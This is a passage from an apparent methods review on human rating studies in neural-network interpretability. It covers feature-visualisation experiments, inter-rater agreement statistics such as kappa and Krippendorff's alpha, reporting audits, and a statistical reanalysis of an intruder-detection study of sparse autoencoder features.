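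Smith and Little say researchers should instead recruit more people when they want to estimate a property of a population, when observation changes what they observe, or when they can get only a little data from each person. They also require that earlier trials don't strongly affect later ones.

Suppose a baseline has one rater do 10 forced-choice trials on each of 40 features, 20 from each of two SAEs. The total of 400 trials is respectable for a psychophysical observer. Each SAE gets 200 trials, so at 70% accuracy the standard error from the trials is about 3 points per SAE and between 4 and 5 points for the difference. If the rater scores 20 points higher on one SAE, that is a solid result for this person and these features. A second rater who shows the same difference has replicated it, so this part of the small-*N* defence carries over well.

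The defence doesn't cover claims about single features, because each feature has only 10 trials and a standard error of about 14 points. Carryover may also keep those trials from being independent. The defence also doesn't cover claims about all the other features in the two SAEs, which require a larger sample of features, however many trials the rater does on these 40.

The tradition of using authors as observers only partly suits interpretability research. It works in vision science largely because the tasks have correct answers, so an author who hopes for a high score can't get one by judging generously. This also holds for intruder detection if the author doesn't already know the features, but not for rating features on a scale.

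### Do attractive images explain a unit?

The Tübingen experiments tested *feature visualisation*, a popular way of explaining units in image networks. The method starts with an image of random noise and changes the pixels step by step to raise a unit's activation. On its own, this produces noisy images, so researchers add constraints to make them look more natural. A version that Chris Olah and colleagues published in 2017 produces striking pictures of eyes, fur, wheels and spirals, and many researchers have built on it.

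Researchers had reason to prefer these synthetic images to ordinary photographs that activate the same unit, because a synthetic image should contain only what the unit responds to. If a unit responds to dog eyes, the photographs will also show dog faces, and a viewer can't tell which of the two matters. But the evidence that synthetic images helped people understand units better was mostly researchers' own impressions, and they often published hand-picked examples.

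Borowski and colleagues turned the question into a forced choice, using GoogLeNet, an image classifier from 2014. The rater saw nine reference images that strongly activated a unit on one side of the screen and nine that activated it least on the other. In the middle were two new photographs, one from each extreme, and the rater had to choose the one that would strongly activate the unit. The reference images were either synthetic or natural, and as a further control some trials had none. The experimenters made the task as easy as they could by using extreme photographs, setting no time limit and giving feedback after every trial, so the scores approximate an upper limit on how much the images help.

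The first experiment had 10 raters who were familiar with image networks. They sat in a darkened room with their heads on a chin rest and judged 45 units under each of the three conditions. The order of the natural and synthetic blocks alternated from rater to rater. Raters were close to chance without reference images and right 82% of the time with synthetic ones, so the synthetic images did help. With natural images, which Borowski and colleagues had included only as a simple baseline, raters were right 92% of the time. They were also more confident and on average 3.7 seconds faster than with synthetic images.

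A second experiment, with 23 raters and 80 units, varied how many reference images people saw. With the original display of nine images from each extreme, accuracy was 91% for natural images and 72% for synthetic ones. With a single strongly activating image, it fell to 73% for natural images and about 65% for synthetic ones. Accuracy was higher for natural images in all four versions of the display.

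Borowski and colleagues also asked their raters to score how intuitive the synthetic images were as explanations, from −100 to +100, for three units hand-picked as easy to interpret. The scores varied widely, and the average was neutral. The researchers' own impressions were no more reliable, since they were often surprised that raters had found the correct answer.

One objection is that the test favoured natural images, because the two images raters chose between were also natural. A rater could match a photograph of a bird to other photographs of birds without understanding much about the unit. Borowski and colleagues reply that researchers mostly want to know how a network behaves on natural images. This is reasonable, but it doesn't address the claim that synthetic images are better for isolating what causes a unit to activate.

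Zimmermann and colleagues (2021) tested that claim with a different task. Raters saw two copies of one strongly activating photograph, each with a plain square covering a different part, and had to say which copy still activated the unit more. Someone who knows that a unit responds to a dog's eyes should expect covering the eyes to reduce its activation more than covering the grass. Since both copies come from the same photograph, raters can't choose between them by matching the general subject.

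The study involved 323 crowdworkers and 18 units, and the analysis used 50 people in each of five conditions, all of whom had passed the checks. Without reference images, people were right 60% of the time. They scored between 66% and 68% with synthetic images, natural images, a mixture of the two, or natural images blurred everywhere except in the most important part. Every kind of reference image helped a little, and synthetic images had no clear advantage.

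The 67% score is weaker evidence that people understood the units than a comparison with guessing (50%) suggests, because people in the control condition achieved most of the gain from 50% to 67% with no information about the unit. Simple rules did better than the people in the control condition. Always choosing the copy in which the main object was less covered gave 63%, and so did always choosing the copy whose square covered the plainer area.

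The two first authors did the whole task themselves to check whether the crowdworkers hadn't tried hard enough to benefit from the synthetic images. The authors scored only 1 to 6% better. This is a sensible use of authors as raters, because the main result doesn't rest on their scores, which serve as an upper bound. They knew the task perfectly and had every reason to make an effort, and seeing the same photographs several times could also have helped them.

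Crowdworkers' answers weren't random, but agreement between them was low (average kappa was at most 0.40). Two or three raters in such a task wouldn't be the near-identical replications that Smith and Little describe in vision science. Some of the disagreement must come from guessing on hard trials, though, so it doesn't show that people understood the units differently.

The same paper reports an online repeat of Borowski and colleagues' experiment, designed to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect half as large as the original. The 260 crowdworkers did nine main trials each, and their accuracy was 84% with natural images and 65% with synthetic ones. The 10 people in the laboratory had therefore ranked the two kinds of image correctly, but their results were a less reliable guide to absolute accuracy. Accuracy with synthetic images was 82% in the first experiment, 72% in the second and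 65% online. A drop isn't surprising, because the three experiments used partly different units and different kinds of raters.

These experiments overturned a belief based largely on how the images looked. Synthetic images do help people predict what a unit responds to, but natural examples, which are much easier to obtain, are better in one task and about as good in the other.

### Larger networks and a better visualisation method

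In 2023, Zimmermann and colleagues used the original task to test whether the units of larger and more accurate networks are easier to understand. One might expect so because a larger network has more units, so it might pack fewer concepts into each one, and because networks trained on more data make errors more like people's. The study covered nine networks with 6.8 to 89 million parameters, some trained on about a million images and others on 400 million. More than 1,900 crowdworkers judged 767 units.

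Scale didn't make units easier for people to interpret. With natural reference images, people were right about 80% of the time for every network, and they did no better on any of the newer networks than on GoogLeNet. They again did better with natural images than with synthetic ones for every network where the study tested both. Earlier researchers had expected clearer synthetic images from one of these networks, which was trained to resist small, deliberately misleading changes to its input.

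The 80% depends heavily on how easy the task was. For two of the networks, the researchers replaced the most extreme photographs with slightly less extreme ones, from the 99th percentile of a unit's activation, and left the reference images unchanged. Accuracy dropped sharply, and with synthetic reference images it came close to chance. The units that were easiest in the original task didn't necessarily stay easy. People had evidently learned to recognise what activates a unit most, which isn't the same as knowing how it behaves in general. This problem affects the comparison between networks less, because the researchers used the same task for all nine, but they tried the harder version on only two.

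Few researchers work this way because it is expensive. The study estimates that testing all of the roughly 7,000 units in GoogLeNet would take more than 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000. Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, have since built an automated substitute for the raters and checked it against these human data.

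In *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) used the occlusion task to test MACO, a new visualisation method that forces synthetic images to have the same mixture of coarse and fine detail as natural photographs. They recruited 191 people online and randomly assigned each to one of four conditions: Olah's method, two versions of MACO, or no reference images. Each person did 57 trials, covering 19 object classes in three networks.

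A pilot with 42 people revealed a flaw in the task. People who saw no reference images were right 83% of the time, because one of the two squares often covered only background, which made the answer obvious. Without this control condition, Fel and colleagues might have taken scores above 80% as evidence that their images explained the networks. For the main study, they moved the background square to another object or another part of the same object.

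Participants gave significantly more correct answers with either version of MACO than with Olah's method or with no images. The odds of a correct answer were about 2 to 2.5 times those in the control condition. The study did not test natural photographs, which had earlier beaten Olah's method, so it remains unknown whether MACO is better than natural photographs.

Fel and colleagues' rule for excluding people is less convincing than those in the Tübingen studies. They removed 17 people who scored significantly below chance. If all 191 had been guessing, about six would be expected to score that low, so some of the 17 had probably misunderstood the question and chosen the wrong image on purpose. But an image that misleads people about a unit would also push scores below chance, and removing those people would make the image look better than it is. Catch trials avoid this problem because they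 identify confused people without using their answers on the main trials.

The table summarises the designs.

| Experiment | Raters analysed | Units | Main trials per rater | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borowski and colleagues, first experiment | 10 | 45 | 135 | Natural images 92%, synthetic 82% |
| Borowski and colleagues, second experiment | 23 | 80 | 160 | Natural 91%, synthetic 72% with the full display |
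| Zimmermann and colleagues, 2021, online repeat | 260 | 9 | 9 | Natural 84%, synthetic 65% |
| Zimmermann and colleagues, 2021, occlusion task | 250, plus two authors | 18 | 18 | 66–68% with any images, 60% without |
| Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023 | 63 per network and kind of image | 84 per network | 40 | About 80% with natural images, no gain from scale |
| Fel and colleagues, 2023 | 174 | 57 | 57 | MACO better than Olah's method and than no images |

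The later experiments use more people and give each person fewer trials, which departs from the small-*N* tradition. This suits crowdworkers, who tend to lose focus in long sessions, but few of them did enough trials for their individual data to count as a replication. The experiments do collect many responses for each unit, with 10 per condition in the first laboratory experiment and 30 or more in most of the later ones. Even so, Borowski and colleagues warned that their results for single units might be noisy, because each rested on only 10 responses.

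### When "no significant difference" means little

Borowski and colleagues also report two findings that would be convenient for anyone running a small baseline. The 10 experts in the second experiment did not perform significantly better or worse than the 13 lay people (*p* = 0.44), which suggests that researchers can hire raters without special training. Raters in the first experiment did not do significantly better on units hand-picked as interpretable than on randomly chosen ones, which suggests that published examples aren't badly misleading.

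A non-significant difference isn't evidence of equality unless the study could have detected a difference that matters. As *How Many Participants Do We Have to Include in Properly Powered Experiments?* explains, studies with too few people miss true effects most of the time. Suppose that people's overall accuracy varied by about 5 percentage points within each group. The standard error of the difference between experts and lay people would then be

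$$5\sqrt{\frac{1}{13} + \frac{1}{10}} \approx 2.1 \text{ points}$$

and the 95% interval would extend more than 4 points on either side of the observed difference. The experiment is good evidence against a large advantage for experts in this task, but not against an advantage of a few points. Matching photographs also takes little special knowledge, so the result may not carry over to features that respond to grammar or computer code.

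The comparison of hand-picked and random units is a clearer warning against treating a non-significant result as evidence of no effect. Borowski and colleagues found no significant difference when they tested natural images (*p* = 0.59) and synthetic images (*p* = 0.18) separately. When they combined the two kinds of image in one analysis, hand-picked units were significantly easier (*p* = 0.035). They conclude that the effect, if it exists, is small, which is a fair reading.

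The same problem affects a negative result from Fel and colleagues. They found no significant difference between Olah's method and a control condition with no images, and concluded that the method doesn't help people understand deeper networks. But on the logarithmic scale of their analysis, MACO was 0.69 above the control and 0.43 above Olah's method, which puts Olah's method 0.26 above the control. For someone who starts at 60% accuracy, this is a rise to about 66%, almost the same gain that Zimmermann and colleagues reported as significant in 2021. If the standard error is 0.13, as for the comparisons that Fel and colleagues report in full, the 95% interval runs from about zero to 0.5 before any correction for multiple comparisons. The data are therefore compatible with either no benefit or a useful one.

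The 2023 study by Zimmermann and colleagues shows how to make a negative result informative. The first authors and other lab members ran a pilot to measure how much units vary. The researchers decided that a difference of 10 percentage points between two networks would matter in practice, and calculated that they needed about 86 units per network to detect it reliably. They settled on 84 units with 30 responses each, which divided evenly among 63 people. If units vary as much as they did in the pilot, the 95% interval for the difference between two networks extends about 4.5 points either way. When two networks score almost the same in such a study, readers can rule out a difference of 10 points.

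## What does annotation research ask of a gold standard?

Researchers can check raters' answers in a forced-choice experiment, where the right answer is known, but they can't check a rating of 12 points for a feature's interpretability, because there is no answer key for such ratings. Communication researchers have the same problem when they ask people to judge the tone of newspaper articles, as do computational linguists when they ask people to label sentences by meaning. Both groups have worked out when such labels are good enough to serve as a *gold standard*, meaning labels that researchers treat as the truth.

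### Rules for reproducible labels

Hayes and Krippendorff (2007), in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, name three kinds of reliability. Labels are stable if the same person gives them again later, reproducible if other people give them under the same instructions, and accurate if they match a known standard. Most of the rules in annotation research concern reproducibility, which Hayes and Krippendorff consider the strongest and most practical kind to test. Artstein and Poesio (2008), in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, summarise Krippendorff's conditions for testing reproducibility.

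Raters need complete written instructions that don't change once labeling starts. Computational linguists often add instructions as hard cases turn up, so early and late labels follow different rules. Researchers can avoid this by developing the instructions on practice items and then having raters label new ones.

Researchers should also say how they chose the raters, so that others can recruit similar people. Krippendorff doubts that long-term collaborators make good raters, because they may agree because they know the purpose of the research rather than because they followed the instructions. Artstein and Poesio accept experts more readily, since only experts can make some useful judgements. They still want agreement between experts to be measured, as evidence that other experts would give similar labels.

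Raters must work independently. If they discuss each item before deciding, nobody can tell whether other raters would have reached the same labels, even if the labels are excellent. In the study by Kissane and colleagues, for example, two authors inspected features "collectively". Raters can still discuss their disagreements afterwards if the researchers keep the original answers. The researchers then need to say whether they settled disagreements by majority vote, averaging, discussion or a third person's decision, because the final labels depend on the method.

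Measuring agreement takes at least two raters, and Krippendorff asks for at least three. They don't all have to label everything. In computational linguistics, one person often labels most of the data, and several people label a small shared part. For a study of 300 features at three minutes each, a second rater could label a random 50 in two and a half hours.

The shared sample also has to be large enough. Krippendorff's rule is that each label should occur often enough to produce at least five agreements by chance. If two raters each use a label for a share *p* of *n* items, they will both choose it by chance about *np*² times, so the rule requires

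$$n \geq \frac{5}{p^2}$$

A label that applies to half the items requires a sample of 20, and one that applies to a tenth requires 500. Three equally common labels require 45. For Liu and colleagues, two researchers labelled 40 features "equivalent", "shift" or "break", which is slightly too few even if the three labels were equally common.

### Why 95% agreement can be poor

The simplest measure of agreement is the percentage of items on which two raters give the same label. Suppose that two raters judge whether each of 100 features is interpretable, with these results:

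| | B: interpretable | B: not interpretable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: interpretable | 94 | 3 | 97 |
| A: not interpretable | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Total | 96 | 4 | 100 |

They agree on 95 features. But both raters accept almost everything, so they would agree on most features even if they accepted and rejected them at random. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this. It uses the formula for kappa given earlier, (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ), and calculates chance agreement from how often each rater uses each label:

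$$p_e = \sum_k p_A(k)\,p_B(k) = 0.97 \times 0.96 + 0.03 \times 0.04 = 0.932$$

$$\kappa = \frac{0.95 - 0.932}{1 - 0.932} \approx 0.26$$

If each rater had accepted about half the features and they had still agreed on 95, kappa would have been about 0.90.

Some statisticians call it a paradox that such high agreement can give such a low kappa. Artstein and Poesio consider the low value justified, because reliable raters must be able to tell the categories apart. In the example, A rejected three features and B rejected four, but they had only one rejection in common. A researcher who wanted a list of uninterpretable features could not rely on either rater. The disagreement hardly matters for the claim that about 96% of features are interpretable, because the two raters' totals are almost the same.

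Kappa is also unstable when one label is rare. If the raters had both rejected one more of the features that they both accepted, kappa would have risen from 0.26 to 0.42. Some researchers use a coefficient that depends less on how common each label is. *CAVE* (2025), a dataset of images that contain something odd, uses Gwet's AC2 for its unbalanced ratings and reports agreement of 0.76 on the complexity of the oddities, much higher than the usual coefficients gave. Because the choice of coefficient can make agreement on the same ratings look high or low, it helps to publish the table of counts as well, as Artstein and Poesio recommend.

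Raw percentages need the same caution when one rater is a language model. The 97.3% match between people and the model judge in *C²R* is a raw percentage, and the correlation between their scores was 0.74.

### Krippendorff's alpha and degrees of disagreement

Cohen's kappa works for two raters and treats every disagreement as equally serious. *Krippendorff's alpha* works for any number of raters, allows for missing ratings, and can count a near miss as less serious than a large disagreement. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, gives its general form as

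$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Here *D*ₒ is the average disagreement between two ratings of the same item, and *D*ₑ is the average disagreement between two ratings drawn at random from the whole study. For plain labels, a disagreement counts as 1 and an agreement as 0. For numerical ratings, the usual measure is the squared difference, so ratings of 4 and 5 count as a disagreement of 1, and ratings of 1 and 5 count as 16. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and an alpha of 0 means the ratings are unrelated to the items.

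In an example from Hayes and Krippendorff, five people used a four-point scale, from "sure loser" to "likely winner", to rate how 40 newspaper articles portrayed a candidate's chances. Alpha was 0.76 (95% interval 0.71 to 0.81) when the calculation took the order of the scale into account, but 0.48 when it treated the four points as unrelated labels. The higher figure is fairer because most disagreements were between neighbouring points.

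For plain labels, alpha and kappa usually give similar values, and both are 0.26 in the example with 100 features. Alpha calculates chance agreement from all the raters' labels combined, while Cohen's kappa calculates it from each rater's labels separately. Hayes and Krippendorff object that kappa therefore rises when raters differ systematically, for instance when one is stricter than the other.

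Liu and colleagues' raters, for example, agreed on 28 of 40 features, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.576, which implies a chance agreement of about 29%. Two raters who used the three labels in the same proportions would agree by chance at least a third of the time, so these raters must have used them in different proportions. The only counts that fit the published figures are those in which one rater gave a certain label to 19 or 20 features and the other gave it to 7 or 8, so in nearly all 12 disagreements the first rater chose that label and the second did not.

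Alpha would be about 0.55 or 0.56, so the choice of coefficient makes little difference here. The paper's figure of 70.7% depends on whether the disputed label was "equivalent". If one rater chose "equivalent" where the other chose "shift", the first would count about half the features as not equivalent and the second about 80%. A table of the labels would show whether this happened.

Computational linguists adopted Krippendorff's convention that agreement values above 0.8 are good and values from 0.67 to 0.8 allow tentative conclusions. Krippendorff later called even 0.8 a fairly low standard. Medical researchers often use a more lenient scale on which 0.4 to 0.6 is "moderate" and 0.6 to 0.8 is "substantial". Artstein and Poesio found in their own work that only values above 0.8 ensured labels of reasonable quality, but they doubt that one threshold suits every purpose.

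Small samples also make such thresholds hard to apply. By a standard approximation, the 95% interval for the kappa of 0.576 runs from about 0.38 to 0.78. The interval for the kappa of 0.826 on Liu and colleagues' pass-or-fail decisions runs from about 0.64 to nearly 1. Testing whether kappa differs from zero doesn't help, because raters can agree more often than chance would predict and still be far too unreliable.

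Liu and colleagues also chose features with a range of scores, whereas Hayes and Krippendorff ask for a random sample. This probably matters little for the pass-or-fail figure. In the full set of 250 features, 80% passed all the system's tests. If the raters had also passed 80% of a random sample and still agreed on 92.5% of its features, kappa would have been about 0.77.

### Raters can agree and be wrong

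Reliable labels can still be invalid. Artstein and Poesio compare raters to two witnesses who share a prejudice and give the same false account. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, treat labelling as measurement and split each label into parts, which makes the problem easy to see. In their model, the label that rater *i* gives item *j* on occasion *t* is

$$Y_{ijt} = \mu_j + \beta_j + \rho_i + \sigma_{ijt}$$

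where *μ*ⱼ is the true value, *β*ⱼ is an error that comes from the item itself, *ρ*ᵢ is the rater's lasting tendency, and *σ*ᵢⱼₜ is a momentary error from tiredness or distraction. The difference between raters A and B on the same item and occasion is

$$Y_{Ajt} - Y_{Bjt} = (\rho_A - \rho_B) + (\sigma_{Ajt} - \sigma_{Bjt})$$

Neither the true value nor the item's own error remains. Agreement is therefore evidence about raters' habits and lapses, but not about errors that everyone makes because of the material.

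One of the features that Liu and colleagues studied illustrates such an error. Its 45 examples on Neuronpedia consisted mostly of the English word "the". When Liu and colleagues fed the model nearly every token in its vocabulary, they found 22 that activated the feature, including "InThe" and Italian words for "in the" such as "nella". None of the 22 appeared in the Neuronpedia examples. Any number of careful raters who saw only those examples could have agreed on the label "the word *the*" and missed most of the pattern.

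Researchers can also raise agreement by making labels less informative. Artstein and Poesio describe this for word senses, where annotators choose the dictionary meaning a word has in a sentence. In one study, annotators agreed 71% of the time on fine distinctions and 82% of the time after the researchers had grouped related meanings. Grouping may be sensible if the fine distinctions don't matter. But raters would also agree easily on a broad feature label such as "plural nouns" because it is less informative.

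Low agreement is a more serious warning. If two raters often give different labels, either at least one of them is often wrong or the question has no single answer.

### When disagreement is information

In *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, the computational linguist Barbara Plank (2022) argues that researchers too often assume a question has a single answer. She accepts a single gold label for questions such as whether an image contains a bird, but not for many questions about language, such as whether a comment is toxic. People may disagree because a case is ambiguous, the question is subjective, or several answers are correct. Plank calls such disagreement *human label variation* and distinguishes it from errors such as slips of attention, but a majority vote removes both.

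Genuine variation appears to be common. Plank cites a study on inferences between sentences, which found plausible variation in at least 20% of its data. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites an analysis of two datasets in which people compared or rated answers from language models. Raters disagreed on more than 30% of the examples, and fewer than a quarter of those disagreements were due purely to error. Plank therefore asks researchers to publish each rater's labels, at least for a small part of the data.

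This argument applies to only some of the questions in interpretability research. Whether a feature activates on a given text is a fact about the network, so a rater who predicts it wrongly has made an error. But how easy a feature is to understand depends partly on the rater. A programmer may see at once that a feature responds to unclosed brackets, while another rater sees only scattered punctuation. Averaging their ratings would hide the most useful finding, that the feature is clear to people who know code.

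Disagreement over a description can also be a clue about the feature. If one rater writes "legal documents" and another writes "the word *shall*", the feature may have two meanings, or it may respond to "shall" only in legal documents. Researchers can test these possibilities by running new texts through the network. Some raters record such doubts in notes. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* examined human-labelled features, 70 of which have an additional note, and 39 of those notes contain hedges such as "mostly" or "sometimes" that the short labels leave out.

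Chew and colleagues propose choosing between the two views by comparing how well two statistical models fit the labels. One model assumes a truth shared by all raters, and the other allows a separate truth for each rater. The comparison requires several raters and many shared items, so most interpretability baselines are too small for it.

### How often researchers follow the rules

In *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) checked how well researchers in language processing report their human evaluations. They used keywords and language models to search 9,172 papers published at major conferences from 2023 to 2025 for those in which people judged long generated texts. They then drew a sample from 2024 and 2025 and coded 284 papers by hand, using a 20-item checklist that included the instructions, the number of raters, pay, agreement and the handling of disagreements.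 A paper received credit for giving any information on an item.

The median paper reported 7 of the 20 items, although Mei and colleagues expect most studies to report 15 or 16. Only five papers reported more than 13.

| Item | Share of the 284 papers |
|---|---|
| Number of items rated | 85% |
| Number of raters | 77% |
| Instructions for raters | 52% |
| Agreement between raters | 46% |
| How researchers resolved disagreements | 31% |
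| Standard errors, standard deviations or confidence intervals | about 10% |
| A power analysis to choose the sample size | 0% |

A power analysis calculates how many ratings a study needs to detect a difference of a given size. The median number of raters was three and the median number of rated items was 170, each among papers that reported that number. Authors served as raters in 13% of the papers that described their raters.

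The audit measures reporting, so some researchers may have followed rules they didn't mention. It also has some of the weaknesses it describes. All five coders were among its authors, and most papers had only one coder. Mei and colleagues measured agreement on only five papers, by comparing three of the coders with the two lead authors' joint answers. For yes-or-no questions, agreement was 81% and kappa was 0.51, well below Krippendorff's threshold. The paper's sample paragraph, meant as a model for reporting, gives different figures for the same study, 73% and 0.54.

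These weaknesses make the mid-range percentages uncertain, such as the 52% for instructions, but they can hardly explain the main result. Coders would have had to miss about eight items in a typical paper to account for the gap between 7 and 15, and one of the lead authors rechecked 105 of the other coders' papers.

Interpretability studies use about as many raters as these papers do. They may report agreement less often, since only two of the eleven hand-picked studies compared earlier did so.

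In a second audit, Wei and colleagues (2025) reviewed more than a hundred baselines in which people take the same test as an AI model, and published a checklist for designing and reporting such studies. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a later standard for reporting tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities, similarly requires developers to give the number of participants, their qualifications, how they were recruited, the test conditions and any differences between the human test and the model's. Such details are often missing in other fields. *HumanVQA* (2026) found a time limit reported for only one of 49 human baselines for tests of image understanding.

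### Which rules suit interpretability research

Some of the rules suit any human baseline and take almost no effort to follow. Researchers can always publish the instructions, say who the raters were and whether they worked alone, and release the individual answers. They can justify the sample size with one calculation.

Agreement between raters matters most when nobody can check their answers directly, as with ratings of interpretability, judgements of how plausible an explanation is, and labels such as "shift" and "break". In these cases, a study with one rater can't show that anyone else would have given the same answers.

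Agreement between raters matters much less when the network's activations provide the right answer, as in intruder detection, because the researcher can measure accuracy directly and raters can agree on a wrong answer. Even a single rater's accuracy is then meaningful, whereas one person's opinion would not be enough on a task without a right answer. A second rater is still useful for checking whether errors are random or whether the material misleads people in the same way.

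Liu and colleagues use activations to test descriptions without asking people. A language model writes some texts that fit the description and others that narrowly fail to fit it, and the researchers run both through the network. If the description is good, the first group activates the feature and the second does not. On 100 features, the descriptions scored 91.4% on a measure that combines the two success rates. The score doesn't depend on human agreement, but it does depend on the language model's judgement of which texts fit the description. If the language model misreads a correct description, the score will be too low.

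The requirement for a fixed set of categories fits description tasks badly, because each feature may need a label that nobody has thought of. Alpha could in principle handle free descriptions, but someone would have to decide how far "plural nouns" is from "words for groups of people", and that decision can determine the result. In a study of what pronouns such as "this" refer to in dialogue, Artstein and Poesio obtained alphas from 0.122 to 0.998 from the same annotations, depending on how they measured the distance between answers. A more informative check is to give each rater's description to someone else and see how well that person predicts the feature's activations, since the similarity of two descriptions may not show whether they work equally well.

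## How much can a few trials per feature and one or two raters show?

Many human baselines give each feature a dozen or so trials, all from one or two people. The intruder study by Paulo and Belrose is a good case for working out what such data can support. Its July 2025 preprint and its paper at ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference, cover different numbers of features.

### The intruder study

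The features came from SAEs trained on four layers of SmolLM2 135M, a small language model. In each trial, the rater saw five snippets of 32 tokens, one of which, the intruder, activated a different feature. Highlighting marked the tokens on which the feature was active. The intruder had about as many highlighted tokens, chosen at random, so raters couldn't identify it by its lack of highlighting.

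Paulo and Belrose divided each feature's activations into ten bands of strength. For each trial, they picked one band at random, without telling the rater which, and drew the four genuine snippets from it. A feature's score is the accuracy over all its trials, so it covers weak activations as well as strong ones.

The two authors were the raters. Gonçalo Paulo ran the experiments, and Nora Belrose did some of the intruder trials. They switched between features at random to limit carryover. They did 10 to 20 trials per feature on average, and only 8 for some. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the LLM judge in the main comparison, did 50 per feature.

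| | Preprint, 2025 | ICLR version, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Features | 56 | 105 |
| Features per layer | about 14 | about 26 |
| Average human accuracy | 65% | 64% |
| Human accuracy on the strongest activations | 78% | 78% |
| Rank correlation between human and Claude's scores | 0.85 | 0.83 |

The results hardly changed when the sample grew from 56 features to 105. In both versions, people scored above 80% on a third of the features and below 30% on one in seven. If the 105 features include the original 56, people averaged about 63% on the 49 new ones, which makes the extension a small but successful replication.

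Another table in the ICLR version gives the correlation between human and LLM intruder scores as 0.75, not 0.83. A different LLM judge is a more likely reason for the gap than the type of correlation. The 0.83 is a rank correlation and the 0.75 is a Pearson correlation, but the Pearson correlation between people and Claude is also 0.83. The corresponding table in the preprint gives 0.84, which matches Claude, while the 0.75 in the ICLR version is close to the figure for Llama 3.1 70B (0.76), which Paulo and Belrose used for their larger automated experiments. They don't name the judge in the ICLR table, so this is an inference.

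The ICLR version also has smaller inconsistencies. The text gives 105 as the number of features used to compare judges, while the table's caption gives 56. The correlation between people and Claude is 0.83 in one half of that table and 0.84 in the other. These inconsistencies don't change the conclusions. The 0.83 correlation is for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, not for LLM judges in general.

### How noisy one feature's score is

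Suppose a rater would find the intruder in 65% of all the trials that could be made from a feature's examples. By the formula given earlier, the standard error of the rater's score would be about 17 percentage points with 8 trials, 15 with 10, 12 with 15, and 11 with 20.

Paulo and Belrose also sort features into five bins, each 20 points wide, from uninterpretable (below 20%) to very highly interpretable (80% and above). The feature with a true accuracy of 65% belongs in the bin from 60% to 80%. With 15 trials, it has a 25% chance of scoring too low and a 17% chance of scoring too high, so it ends up in the wrong bin about two times in five. A feature at 70%, in the middle of the bin, is misplaced about as often. It would need almost 60 trials to have a 90% chance of landing in the right bin, and a feature close to a boundary would need many more.

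The lowest bin has the same problem. If a rater can only guess, the expected score is 20%, which is the boundary between "uninterpretable" and "low" interpretability. After 15 trials of guessing, the feature has a 40% chance of scoring below 20% and a 54% chance of landing in the next bin up. A rater needs 7 correct answers out of 15 to rule out guessing at the usual 5% level. The preprint described features at or below 20% as "clearly" uninterpretable, and the ICLR version changed this to the more accurate "probably".

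Automated tests have the same problem even with more trials. In *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) had a language model do intruder detection on 141 features from a network that predicts protein structures. Each feature got 40 trials on average and passed if the model was right at least half the time. One feature failed with a score of 0.42, although its description linked it to zinc-binding sites and Jedryszek and Crook confirmed that link against a protein database. With 40 trials the standard error is about 0.08, so 0.42 is only one standard error below the pass mark, and the feature could easily have passed with a different sample of examples.

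### Why the correlation can still be high

A correlation across many features can remain strong even when each feature's score is noisy, provided that the features really differ. The paper doesn't give the standard deviation of the human scores, but the published shares of features scoring above 80% and below 30% suggest that it is about 25 points. A feature whose score is off by 12 points may change places with its neighbours in the ranking, but a clear feature will seldom score below an opaque one.

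Reliability measures this. It is the share of the variance in observed scores that comes from real differences between features:

$$\text{reliability} = \frac{\sigma_F^2}{\sigma_F^2 + \sigma_T^2/n} = \frac{n}{n + C}, \qquad C = \frac{\sigma_T^2}{\sigma_F^2}$$

Here σ_F² is the variance of the features' true accuracies, σ_T² is the average variance of a single trial, and *n* is the number of trials per feature. With an average accuracy of 64% and a standard deviation of 25 points, σ_F² is about 0.051, σ_T² is about 0.18, and *C* is about 3.56.

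| Trials per feature | Reliability |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.46 |
| 5 | 0.58 |
| 15 | 0.81 |
| 50 | 0.93 |

The formula is a version of the Spearman–Brown formula from psychological testing, where people take the place of features. Kadlec, Walsh and colleagues (2024), in *A measure of reliability convergence to select and optimize cognitive tasks*, applied it to data from more than 250 people who took memory, attention and perception tests. They showed that when each trial is either right or wrong, researchers can calculate the constant from the mean and variance of the scores. Researchers can therefore use a small pilot to estimate how many trials the full study needs.

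Random error in either set of scores lowers the correlation between them, an effect called attenuation:

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{\text{rel}_{\text{human}} \times \text{rel}_{\text{judge}}}$$

If Claude's scores vary between features about as much as the human scores do, their reliability with 50 trials is 0.93. If Claude and the rater had identical true accuracies on every feature, the expected correlation would then be only √(0.81 × 0.93) ≈ 0.87. The observed 0.83 is close to this ceiling and implies a true correlation of about 0.96, so the small number of trials made Claude's agreement with the rater look slightly weaker than it was.

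The corrected correlation is much less certain than it looks. In *Why many studies of individual differences with inhibition tasks may not localize correlations*, Rouder, Kumar and Haaf (2023) simulated psychological tests with a true correlation of 0.80. The corrected estimates ranged from 0.38 to 1.72, and a tenth of them were above 1, which is impossible for a correlation. Their tests were far noisier than intruder detection, but the correction is sensitive here too. If the human scores had a standard deviation of 22 points instead of 25, the corrected correlation would be 1.02, and with 28 points it would be 0.92. The safe conclusion is that people and Claude largely agree about which features are clear and which are opaque.

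Rouder and colleagues also explain that in such studies, having too few people makes a correlation uncertain, while having too few trials systematically lowers it. With many people and few trials, a researcher gets a precise estimate that is too low. In the intruder study, features take the place of people, so going from 56 to 105 features made the correlation more precise but did not reduce this attenuation.

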